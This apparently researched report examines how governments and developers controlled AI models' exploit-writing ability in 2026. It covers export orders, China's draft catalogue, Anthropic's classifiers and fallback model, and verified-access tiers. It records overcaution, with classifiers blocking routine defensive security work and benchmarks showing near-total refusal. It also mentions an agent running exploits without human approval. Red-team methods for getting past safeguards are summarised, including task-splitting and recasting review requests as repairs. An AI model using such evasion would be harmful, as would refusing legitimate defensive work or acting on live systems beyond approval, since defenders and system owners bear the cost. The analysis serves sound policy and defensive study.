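eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports that Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after it had released the two models. The directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. It applied to foreign nationals inside the United States and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

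Commerce acted under export-control law, whose "deemed exports" rule can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the directive the first known US use of export-control powers to regulate a particular frontier model on national-security grounds. The firm does not identify the regulation Commerce relied on. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the department later dropped a licence requirement, so the directive probably barred foreign nationals from access unless Anthropic first obtained a licence.

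The directive did not require Anthropic to cut off American citizens, but the company shut both models off for everyone because, it said, it couldn't separate users by nationality in real time. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* adds that the directive took effect immediately, which left the company no time to build a check. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

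Checking the nationality of account holders would not have been enough, because many requests reach a model through other companies' software, such as a sales platform or a programming tool. Greenberg Traurig warns that a business with such a connection might unintentionally give foreign employees access. If the clinic's software supplier had an automated tool that sent code to Fable 5 for checking, Anthropic would see the supplier's account, but not the nationality of the programmer whose code the tool sent.

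Findings by Amazon led the government to worry that Fable 5's safeguards might be bypassed. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. According to Greenberg Traurig, the safeguards limited certain cybersecurity tasks, including identifying software vulnerabilities. This second-hand account of the government's reasons does not single out exploit writing.

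The government did not publish the directive, so the public knows its contents mainly from Anthropic's statements and a US official's confirmation that Commerce had suspended foreign nationals' access. The directive suspended access to whole models, so a foreign programmer could no longer use Fable 5 even to explain or repair a flaw, or to write a letter. Nobody can properly cite it as a rule that names or defines exploit code. It also treated the two models alike, although only Fable 5 had safeguards against exploit requests.

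The restriction ended in two steps. On 26 June, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government told Anthropic that it could restore Mythos 5 for "select government organizations". Some accounts describe the recipients more broadly as approved US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that weeks of negotiation had brought "significant progress" and that the company was committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for assessing model security.

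The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Next Web reports that this followed Anthropic's agreement to security commitments. Anthropic had also added a new classifier. The commitments bind Anthropic at most, and other developers cannot learn from them which outputs the government would consider too dangerous.

Officials first cleared Mythos 5, the version without cybersecurity safeguards, for chosen organisations to use again. Four days later, they allowed the guarded version back to the public. This order suggests that they cared a great deal about who was using the model, as Anthropic does when it reserves Mythos 5 for approved users. If they had been concerned only with what a model could write, they would have had more reason to hold back the version without safeguards.

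### The framework that critics call licensing

On the day the government cleared Mythos 5 for selected organisations, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts the episode and cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

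In July, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted that the government had published no procedures, standards or definitions for the voluntary framework that the executive order had called for. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August, but Conner wrote in Lawfare that it was still unpublished on 13 October (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to the framework, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

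Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces represent one critic's view. He argues that the government now decides what standards the strongest models must meet, who may use them early and when they may be released to the public, and that these powers amount to a licensing system. Congress has not expressly authorised one. Developers can still formally refuse a review, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic, and Conner regards the June directive as an implicit threat to all of them. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) had made a related point in June, describing an ad hoc system of company-specific interventions, voluntary frameworks and executive actions that created uncertainty because the government never set out its rules.

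The case for calling this licensing rests mainly on two events. Commerce used a binding order against Anthropic, and two weeks later OpenAI complied with a request. The request changed OpenAI's plans, but OpenAI may have complied because it feared an order, wanted good relations with the government or shared its concern about the model. In an ordinary licensing system, a company that releases a product without approval breaks the law. The executive order expressly disclaims any authority to require approval, and neither event shows what would have happened to a developer that refused.

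Conner writes for a think tank that is strongly critical of the administration, and he warns at length that a president could use the system to reward friends and punish enemies. But he accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He proposes a law that would let the president restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such a law. The Congressional Research Service mentions another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment.

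A company might say that its model "passed" the federal process, or a newspaper might report that the government "approved" it. Because the government hasn't published a standard, readers can't tell from such statements whether the model can write exploits or whether its safeguards stop it from doing so. They can't tell from GPT-5.6's limited release either, because the government asked OpenAI to hold back the whole model rather than a specific ability.

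### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft, Announcement 48, that would add 40 technologies to a national catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the previous edition by a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that nobody may export a prohibited technology from China, while exporters may export a restricted one if they get permission under procedures set out in other Chinese laws.

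The ministries propose 14 prohibitions and 26 restrictions. Two of these entries directly concern cyberattacks. The Commerce Ministry named both in answers to journalists, which the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| Entry | English translation | Proposed control | Nearest category at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 人工智能驱动的恶意代码生成与变异技术 | AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code | Prohibited | Prohibited use, which includes writing ransomware and altering malware to escape detection |
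| 人工智能辅助漏洞挖掘技术 | AI-assisted technology for discovering vulnerabilities | Restricted | Low-risk or high-risk dual use, depending on how hard the flaw is to find |

The ministry justified the first entry by saying that attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, or to get past national security defences. In Global Times' English account, a ministry spokesperson added that the technology could threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity" if malicious groups acquired it. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter that analysed the draft, the cyber entries mainly protect state security, while others, such as those on frontier models and chip design, mainly protect Chinese companies' intellectual property.

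The two entries put attack tools under a stricter rule than tools for finding flaws, broadly as Anthropic's policy does. Exploit generation does not fit clearly under either entry. An exploit is malicious code when a thief uses it, but not obviously when a hired tester does. The second entry's name covers discovering flaws, but neither name includes 漏洞利用, the usual Chinese term for exploiting them. A company that sells a tool for turning patches into exploits could not tell from the names alone whether the draft would prohibit, restrict or not affect its exports. The ministry says that most of the proposed entries come with specific technical criteria, so the detailed wording in the annex matters more than the names.

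The ministry calls the prohibited technology "AI-driven" in the entry's name, but elsewhere in the same answers it speaks of AI "autonomously" driving the generation of malicious code. The second description is narrower. It would fit a system like exploit_agent, the tool that Google found drafting and running exploits without human approval, better than it would fit a chatbot that writes one piece of malware on request.

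The Chinese draft would control the transfer of technology abroad but would generally let foreigners use it. The ministry said that foreign customers could continue to use restricted large models through apps, websites and online services. Installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company that installed it on its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. The American directive of June, by contrast, stopped foreigners from using models that stayed on a US company's service.

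The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, for example through an open-source release or an academic paper. The ban would therefore not stop anyone from taking a published method for generating malicious code with AI out of China. The ministry promises automatic licensing for AI technology that companies want to release as open source, which would let them export it almost as soon as they report it. ChinaTalk observes that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish models before the rules become final.

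Those models could need an export licence under the draft even if nobody considered their hacking skills. ChinaTalk reports that a separate entry would require licences for the core technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), or ranks in the global top ten on one of several measures. No Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have reached the training threshold, but four had crossed the parameter threshold. One was Kimi K3, whose developer, Moonshot AI, publishes its models for anyone to download.

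One part of the announcement took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. According to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and in any other case that the ministry specifies. The company reports the technology's recipient, destination, purpose and approximate value. The requirement also covers deals already under way, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

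Exporters have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. This is difficult for a tool that writes exploits, for the reasons above, so a cautious company would probably register it. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which the ministries introduced a registration duty alongside the draft. It thinks the government wants better data on exports before deciding what to license.

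The public could comment on the draft until 15 November 2026. The proposed prohibitions and licence requirements take effect only when the ministries publish the revised catalogue and it comes into force. Until then, registration does not ban a technology, even one that the ministries propose to prohibit, and the ministries may change, narrow or drop entries.

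## How a hosted model blocks exploit requests

Only the developer can block an exploit request when a user sends it, and only if the model is hosted, meaning it runs on servers that the developer or a partner controls. This works because every request and answer passes through those servers. Anthropic has described its arrangement for Fable 5 in some detail, but other developers may build theirs differently.

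### One request through the layers

If someone sends Fable 5 the code of the clinic's appointment program and asks for an exploit that reads patients' records, the first obstacle is the model's own training. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and the model underlying Fable 5 declines most of them on its own. In tests for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 gave harmless answers to about 97% of harmful requests with no additional safeguards running. The requests covered 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, so the figure is a poor guide to how the model handles exploit requests in particular. Training can also make a model consider the whole conversation. Anthropic's reviewers saw Mythos 5 refuse later requests in a series because of what the earlier ones had already produced.

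This layer is weakest against persuasion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model. A thief who writes that the clinic has hired him is making such a claim. Training can also do little to make Fable 5 behave differently from Mythos 5, because they are the same model and Mythos 5 has to write exploits for approved users.

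Anthropic therefore relies heavily on classifiers, which work in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful security work. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. This avoids running a second language model on every request, which would take a lot of computing power, but harmful requests that the probe misses never reach the second stage.

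The classifiers check both the user's requests and the model's answers, so they can block a working exploit even if the request never used the word "exploit". To train them, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, added imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, and kept adding new attacks from automated red-teamers, which are programs that simulate attackers. It favoured examples of long tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps, because it thinks widespread abuse would come through such tasks.

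Anthropic also checked the classifiers against 410 attempts at ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's test on V8 flaws. The classifiers flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns (steps in the exchange) out of a possible 300. Anthropic does not report how far the model had got by that point, or what happened in the three missed attempts. In another internal test, which The Hacker News (2026) described at launch, the classifiers kept the model from making any progress on a range of offensive tasks, though nobody was trying to evade them.

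Reading a whole conversation helps the classifiers catch an attack that is split across messages. The security company 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past Fable 5's safeguards and failed. It found that the classifiers detected the broader pattern once enough pieces had appeared together, and didn't depend on risky keywords. The same sensitivity can also block honest users. In April 2026, two months before Fable 5's release, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was rejecting security researchers' simple follow-up messages because of something earlier in the conversation, so they had to restart the session.

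When the classifiers flag the clinic request, most of Anthropic's products send it to an older model, Opus 4.8. This limits what an attacker can gain. In a Firefox exploit test with all safeguards off, Opus 4.8 produced a full working exploit in 8.8% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Opus 4.8 also has its own blocks on prohibited and high-risk work, so the exploit request may well fail again. A harmless question flagged by mistake usually still gets an answer, though a weaker one. Mistaken flags therefore harm honest users less than outright refusals would, which makes a strict classifier easier to justify.

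The user also gets a notice. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes an early version from April. He had asked Claude Code to help him find interesting patterns in new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer records a change. He received an error message that he had triggered restrictions on "violative cyber content", with a link to a form for verified access. The notice lets an honest user rephrase or apply for access, but it also shows an attacker which attempts have failed. Evaluators also need to watch for the notice, or they may credit Fable 5 with code that Opus 4.8 wrote.

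The last layer is Anthropic's analysis of past use for patterns of misuse. This could connect requests that look harmless one at a time, such as when an account asks for one component of an exploit each day. It comes too late to stop the first exploit, and it depends on stored conversations. For this reason, Anthropic requires data retention for anyone joining its cyber program, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* page, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic also can't monitor what an attacker does on another company's model.

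### Why a repair request is hard to classify

The clinic request was easy to recognise because the user stated its purpose. If the user asks Fable 5 only to repair the appointment program, the classifiers should let the answer through, even though the repair reveals the flaw, as any published patch does, and testing it would require the same overlong name that an attacker needs.

The research that Moussouris connects with the June export order used a similar approach. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code instead, and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the patches.

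Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses different terms to describe the findings Amazon's researchers reported, stating that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code demonstrating how to exploit one. If both accounts concern the same research, they may differ mostly in what they call the code, since a script that triggers a flaw to test a patch also demonstrates the flaw.

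The two requests were worded differently, but answering either one well requires finding the same flaws in the same code. Blocking the review but allowing the repair therefore keeps little from a user willing to reword the request, while blocking both will stop programmers from using the model to fix their own software.

### The safety margin

In effect, a classifier scores how dangerous a conversation looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the extra blocks would frustrate users.

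The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers first reaches material that was probably harmless anyway, and would have to get further past them to reach dangerous material. Anthropic classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 as minor.

A larger margin catches more harmful requests but also wrongly blocks more harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The looser setting catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, while the stricter one catches 99% and wrongly blocks 3%.

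| Invented example | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 990 |
| Harmful requests let through | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 4,995 | 29,970 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 16% | 3% |

The stricter setting lets through a fifth as many harmful requests as the looser one. It stops 40 more harmful requests but also blocks 24,975 more harmless ones, or about 624 for each additional harmful request stopped. This may be worthwhile if one of the 40 would have produced a reliable browser exploit, but it may not be if all 40 users could have got the same answer from another model.

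Even under the looser setting, about five out of six blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests are far more common. A classifier can therefore be well made even if most of the people it blocks are innocent.

The overall rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. The classifier will probably never block people who use the model to write poems, but it may often block people who defend networks. Suppose 40,000 of the harmless requests in the example came from security work, and the stricter setting's mistakes were all among them. It would block three out of four of the defenders' harmless requests, although the error rate for all harmless requests would still be 3%.

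### What testers got past the safeguards

Before the launch, Anthropic had the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, test Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, the institute's testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cybersecurity, including questions about exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute called these results interim. It had needed to adapt its methods to long tasks, and it warned against treating the time it took as a measure of the safeguards' strength.

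An outside tester whom Anthropic does not name found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences, even when the tester applied 30 public jailbreaks. This result probably differs from the UK institute's because the institute developed its own jailbreak, while the other tester used known ones. It is much stronger evidence that the model resists casual attackers than that it resists determined ones.

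Anthropic also ran two competitions with the security company Gray Swan. The public one tested Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. The private one tested Fable 5 itself, and none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded. Participants couldn't automate attacks on a large scale or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do.

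Anthropic's automated attacker could try another approach after a block. It completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, both with their usual safeguards. Anthropic considers the 5% a minor weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

Another tester, Trajectory Labs, found a method that did produce a Firefox exploit, again from Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. It had developed the method on an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it. This fits Anthropic's stated aim for the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

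The company later spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, it divided the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without showing the model the target or the overall aim. Four of these sessions ended in an exploit, but only after a weaker second model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well unaided. It reports no comparison run to confirm this, so the tests do not establish how much Fable 5.1 helped the attacker.

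### The classifier of 1 July

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, it had a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information that Anthropic considers too vague to help an attacker. CyberScoop reported the figure as 99.9%, or at most one failure in 1,000 attempts, but Anthropic's wording allows for nearly one in 100.

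The "over 99%" figure covers one technique. It does not show how the classifier handles other techniques, or how much someone could vary this one before it counted as a different one. Anthropic has not said how many attempts it made, how many pieces of code it used, or how it decided that an answer was blocked. The technique mostly led the model to identify flaws and produced an exploit demonstration only once, so the figure does not measure how often the classifier blocks exploit generation.

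Repeated attempts also increase an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 63% in 100, and 95% in 300. Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same prompt again may bring the same verdict, and a long run of blocks may draw attention to the account, but an attacker who learns from each block notice may also improve his chances.

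Anthropic's own account suggests that the security gain is small. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not published how much more often. If Anthropic's assessment of the technique is right, the classifier inconveniences programmers to block something attackers could easily get elsewhere.

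Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong." CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributes the judgement to Anthropic, so the article is not independent confirmation.

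CAISI's researchers were in a good position to judge the safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both government bodies had repeated access to its systems during development. But the reported praise covers both the old and new safeguards, so it does not show what the July classifier added. A published report could also show what kinds of attack CAISI tried and whether its findings influenced the Commerce Department's decision to lift the export controls.

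### Legitimate work that the classifiers blocked

Most of the public evidence on blocked defensive work consists of individual accounts. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that during his first tests, Fable 5 had sent his routine tasks in attack detection, incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response among the benign uses that its classifiers are not meant to block. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be flagging anything related to cybersecurity, whether harmless or malicious. Lee's account doesn't include how many tasks were blocked and how many weren't, so it can't establish how common the problem was.

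*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a testing company, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. That result supports CSO's suspicion, though test questions are a poor sample of what defenders ask at work. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

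A measured refusal rate can depend heavily on whether the tester counts fallback answers as refusals. In Anthropic's own test for needless refusals, Fable 5 declined only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Fallback was active, so the test probably did not count a request as refused if the classifiers diverted it and Opus 4.8 answered. The test also covered 16 policy areas, most of which had little to do with software. A company can therefore accurately report almost no refusals even if most of its security customers are getting answers from a weaker model.

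### Later models

Anthropic has since loosened the rules on finding flaws while continuing to block exploit generation. It says Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that any user may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. The classifiers still block such searches in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that customers usually receive. SecurityWeek reports that, at launch, Anthropic forecast about 85% fewer interventions than on Fable 5.

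Fable 5.1 adopted the same rule in September. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the compiled program. That holds for much commercial software, but anyone can read the source code of open-source programs such as Firefox or the Linux kernel. The rule also leaves out defenders who lack the source code, such as a clinic that wants to check an appointment program it bought without it.

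For source code, the guard also appears to have stopped trying to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. It therefore now focuses more on the later stages of an attack, when someone turns a known flaw into a working exploit.

The new policy also clears up some of the uncertainty about proofs of concept. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker on 24 code files, each containing a known flaw. The attacker got the model to identify the flaws and in some cases to write inputs demonstrating them, but not to produce a working exploit. Anthropic says its current policy permits such inputs. If the classifiers apply the policy correctly, the maintainer of the clinic's program should therefore be able to get an overlong name to test his patch.

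Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5. To measure this, it sampled security-related conversations with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Real conversations are a better test than invented questions, but the sample leaves out those the language model found ambiguous, which include many of the tasks that defenders and Anthropic disagree about. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks fewer requests in general, but that comparison is with Fable 5 at launch, before the July classifier made wrong blocks more frequent.

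How strict a model's safeguards are depends partly on what it could do without them. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5, which is much weaker at security work than Mythos 5, safeguards like those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It kept a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is more capable. Further improvements in the models could therefore bring back some of the mistaken blocks that better classifiers have removed. Anthropic also warns users approved through verification that the classifiers may still block security work they are allowed to do.

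## Verified access for defenders and removal of hacking skill before release

A classifier treats the clinic's maintainer and a thief alike because its only input is what they send. Instead of blocking both, a developer can check who its users are and lift some blocks for those it trusts, which works for hosted models. Or it can try to keep a model from acquiring hacking skill at all. The second option matters most for open-weight models, because people who download the weights (the trained parameters) can run the model without the developer's classifiers.

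### Anthropic's three tiers

When Mythos 5 returned after the June export order, access was still limited to selected or approved cybersecurity uses, according to the law firm Jones Walker's news digest on Mondaq. New applicants go through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic divided into three tiers in October 2026. The tiers start with Mythos 5.1 and don't include Mythos 5. Glasswing members keep their existing models on the old terms and move into the highest tier for newer ones.

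The tiers refer to penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system, and to red teams, which carry out such simulated attacks.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, ranking and validating flaws | Penetration tests, attack tools, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
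| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The clinic's maintainer can now apply for Mythos 5.2 on an ordinary paid plan. He shows a government photo ID, describes his security work, and may have to take a live selfie. This partly addresses Moussouris's worry about small defenders. But Defense Access does not include exploit development, so we can no longer infer from a report that someone used Mythos that the exploit safeguards were off.

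Defense Access covers validating vulnerabilities, which sometimes requires a working exploit. It is unclear from Anthropic's description of the tiers whether the maintainer may ask for one.

### What applicants have to prove

An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. A company's own red team must document the company's security programme and the team's qualifications or past work.

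In-house and government teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A classifier can't detect that approval. Anthropic checks who the applicant is but doesn't ask to see the approval for every test, so it still relies on the applicant's word.

Organisations must also attest that they protect their accounts, because someone who stole a tester's login could use it to have exploits written. Red Team Access requires background checks, devices under the organisation's control, and limits on outgoing network traffic. Defense Access requires less, but from 15 December 2026 its members will need phishing-resistant logins and will have to stop using long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model.

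Approval lifts blocks only for the work a tier permits. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which make a service unavailable) and any request that states a malicious intent. By default, members must agree to let Anthropic store their conversations and have people review the cases that automated systems flag. A member who abuses the access may still get an exploit, but Anthropic has a name and a record to investigate.

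Individuals are the largest group left out of exploit development. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can get only Defense Access, however skilled they are. In an earlier account of the programme, Anthropic also said an organisation might not qualify if its main business is not defence, if its country's laws may let others compel access, or if it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so whether a foreign electricity company gets it depends partly on US officials.

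Membership covers an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate approval to use the models for clients, who may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic has begun accepting applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, because these would give access to people Anthropic hasn't checked.

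### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI opened its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, early in 2026 and in April gave the highest tier a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's approach, which then gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI wanted to make defensive tools more widely available while keeping attackers out.

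In August OpenAI introduced two access tiers under the name Daybreak. Many defenders had been running into high refusal rates on the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work such as reviewing code and testing patches. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for security work, and it covers exploit development and penetration tests. Red members need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

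In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI tested what each access tier unlocks by measuring how often its models completed requests for advanced work, such as getting past logins and building exploit chains, which combine several exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
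| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on these requests, although OpenAI said that it removed the external guardrails that screen security requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model still declined because of its own training, and OpenAI had to train a different version to get it to comply. Removing a general model's external guardrails therefore doesn't necessarily give a user access to its exploit-writing ability. OpenAI designed and ran the test, which counts whether a model completed a request, not whether the resulting code worked.

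Individual applicants for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their accounts with a physical security key. OpenAI does not accept individual applications for Red, although some individuals have access as an exception. Organisations describe their security work and may have to supply further evidence. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass the access on to customers.

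OpenAI monitors members' use, and approval doesn't exempt them from data retention. Daybreak also stays off until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects. Someone at an approved organisation can therefore still meet the ordinary safeguards, so a tester who reports that "the verified version" refused a request may not have been using it.

Small defenders may lack the money for such a programme even if they qualify. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidise Daybreak access over six months. Local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register their interest. The subsidy makes defensive access cheaper, but it doesn't help a volunteer maintainer get access to Red.

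### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted access more tightly for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical", its highest level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that only a small group of "alpha testers" could use the model for advanced security work at first. Everyone else would get Astra with stricter safeguards. OpenAI expected these to cause more friction for defenders than it ultimately intended, and it planned to extend access to the advanced functions later through Daybreak Blue.

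An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies already in the trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name them, so outsiders can't check whether it chose them for the importance of the systems they protect, their security practices or their value as customers. Fortune notes that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

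By late November, OpenAI had opened the reduced-refusal version of Astra to organisations in Daybreak Red but not Blue, though it said it was still working on extending access to Blue. The same restriction applies to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. As models improve, the same level of verification gives less access to the best of them. A hospital's security team with Blue access, for example, must choose between a stronger model with ordinary safeguards and an older one, such as GPT-6 Sol, that refuses less.

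### A verified researcher and a ticketing company

Ian Carroll, a security researcher in Anthropic's programme, used Claude Opus 4.7 to find and validate a serious vulnerability at Front Gate Tickets, which sells tickets for most major US music festivals. He obtained administrator-level access and found a way to issue free tickets and expose customers' records. He reported the flaw, and the company said it had fixed the problem within 24 hours and found no sign of abuse. Wired reported the case, and Mondaq carries a summary.

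According to the summary, Carroll reported the flaw "rather than exploit it", meaning that he took no tickets and did no harm. But he had already exploited it in the technical sense by gaining an administrator's powers, so his defensive work depended on the same steps as an attack.

It also exposes a weakness in verification. Carroll says Claude built the technique for getting past the company's firewall largely on its own, faster than he could understand it. Anthropic had checked who he was, which helps in deciding whether to trust his motives but helps less when the model acts on a live system faster than the trusted person can follow. It is also unclear from the summary whether Front Gate had invited the test, and an approved identity doesn't replace the system owner's permission.

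The example of one responsible researcher doesn't show how well the programmes keep out irresponsible applicants. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their checks in detail, but those descriptions give no figures for rejected applicants, suspended members or misuse. Google found that people resell unauthorised access to powerful models, which gives some reason to doubt that identity checks will work unless accounts are also secure.

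### Taking the skill out of an open model

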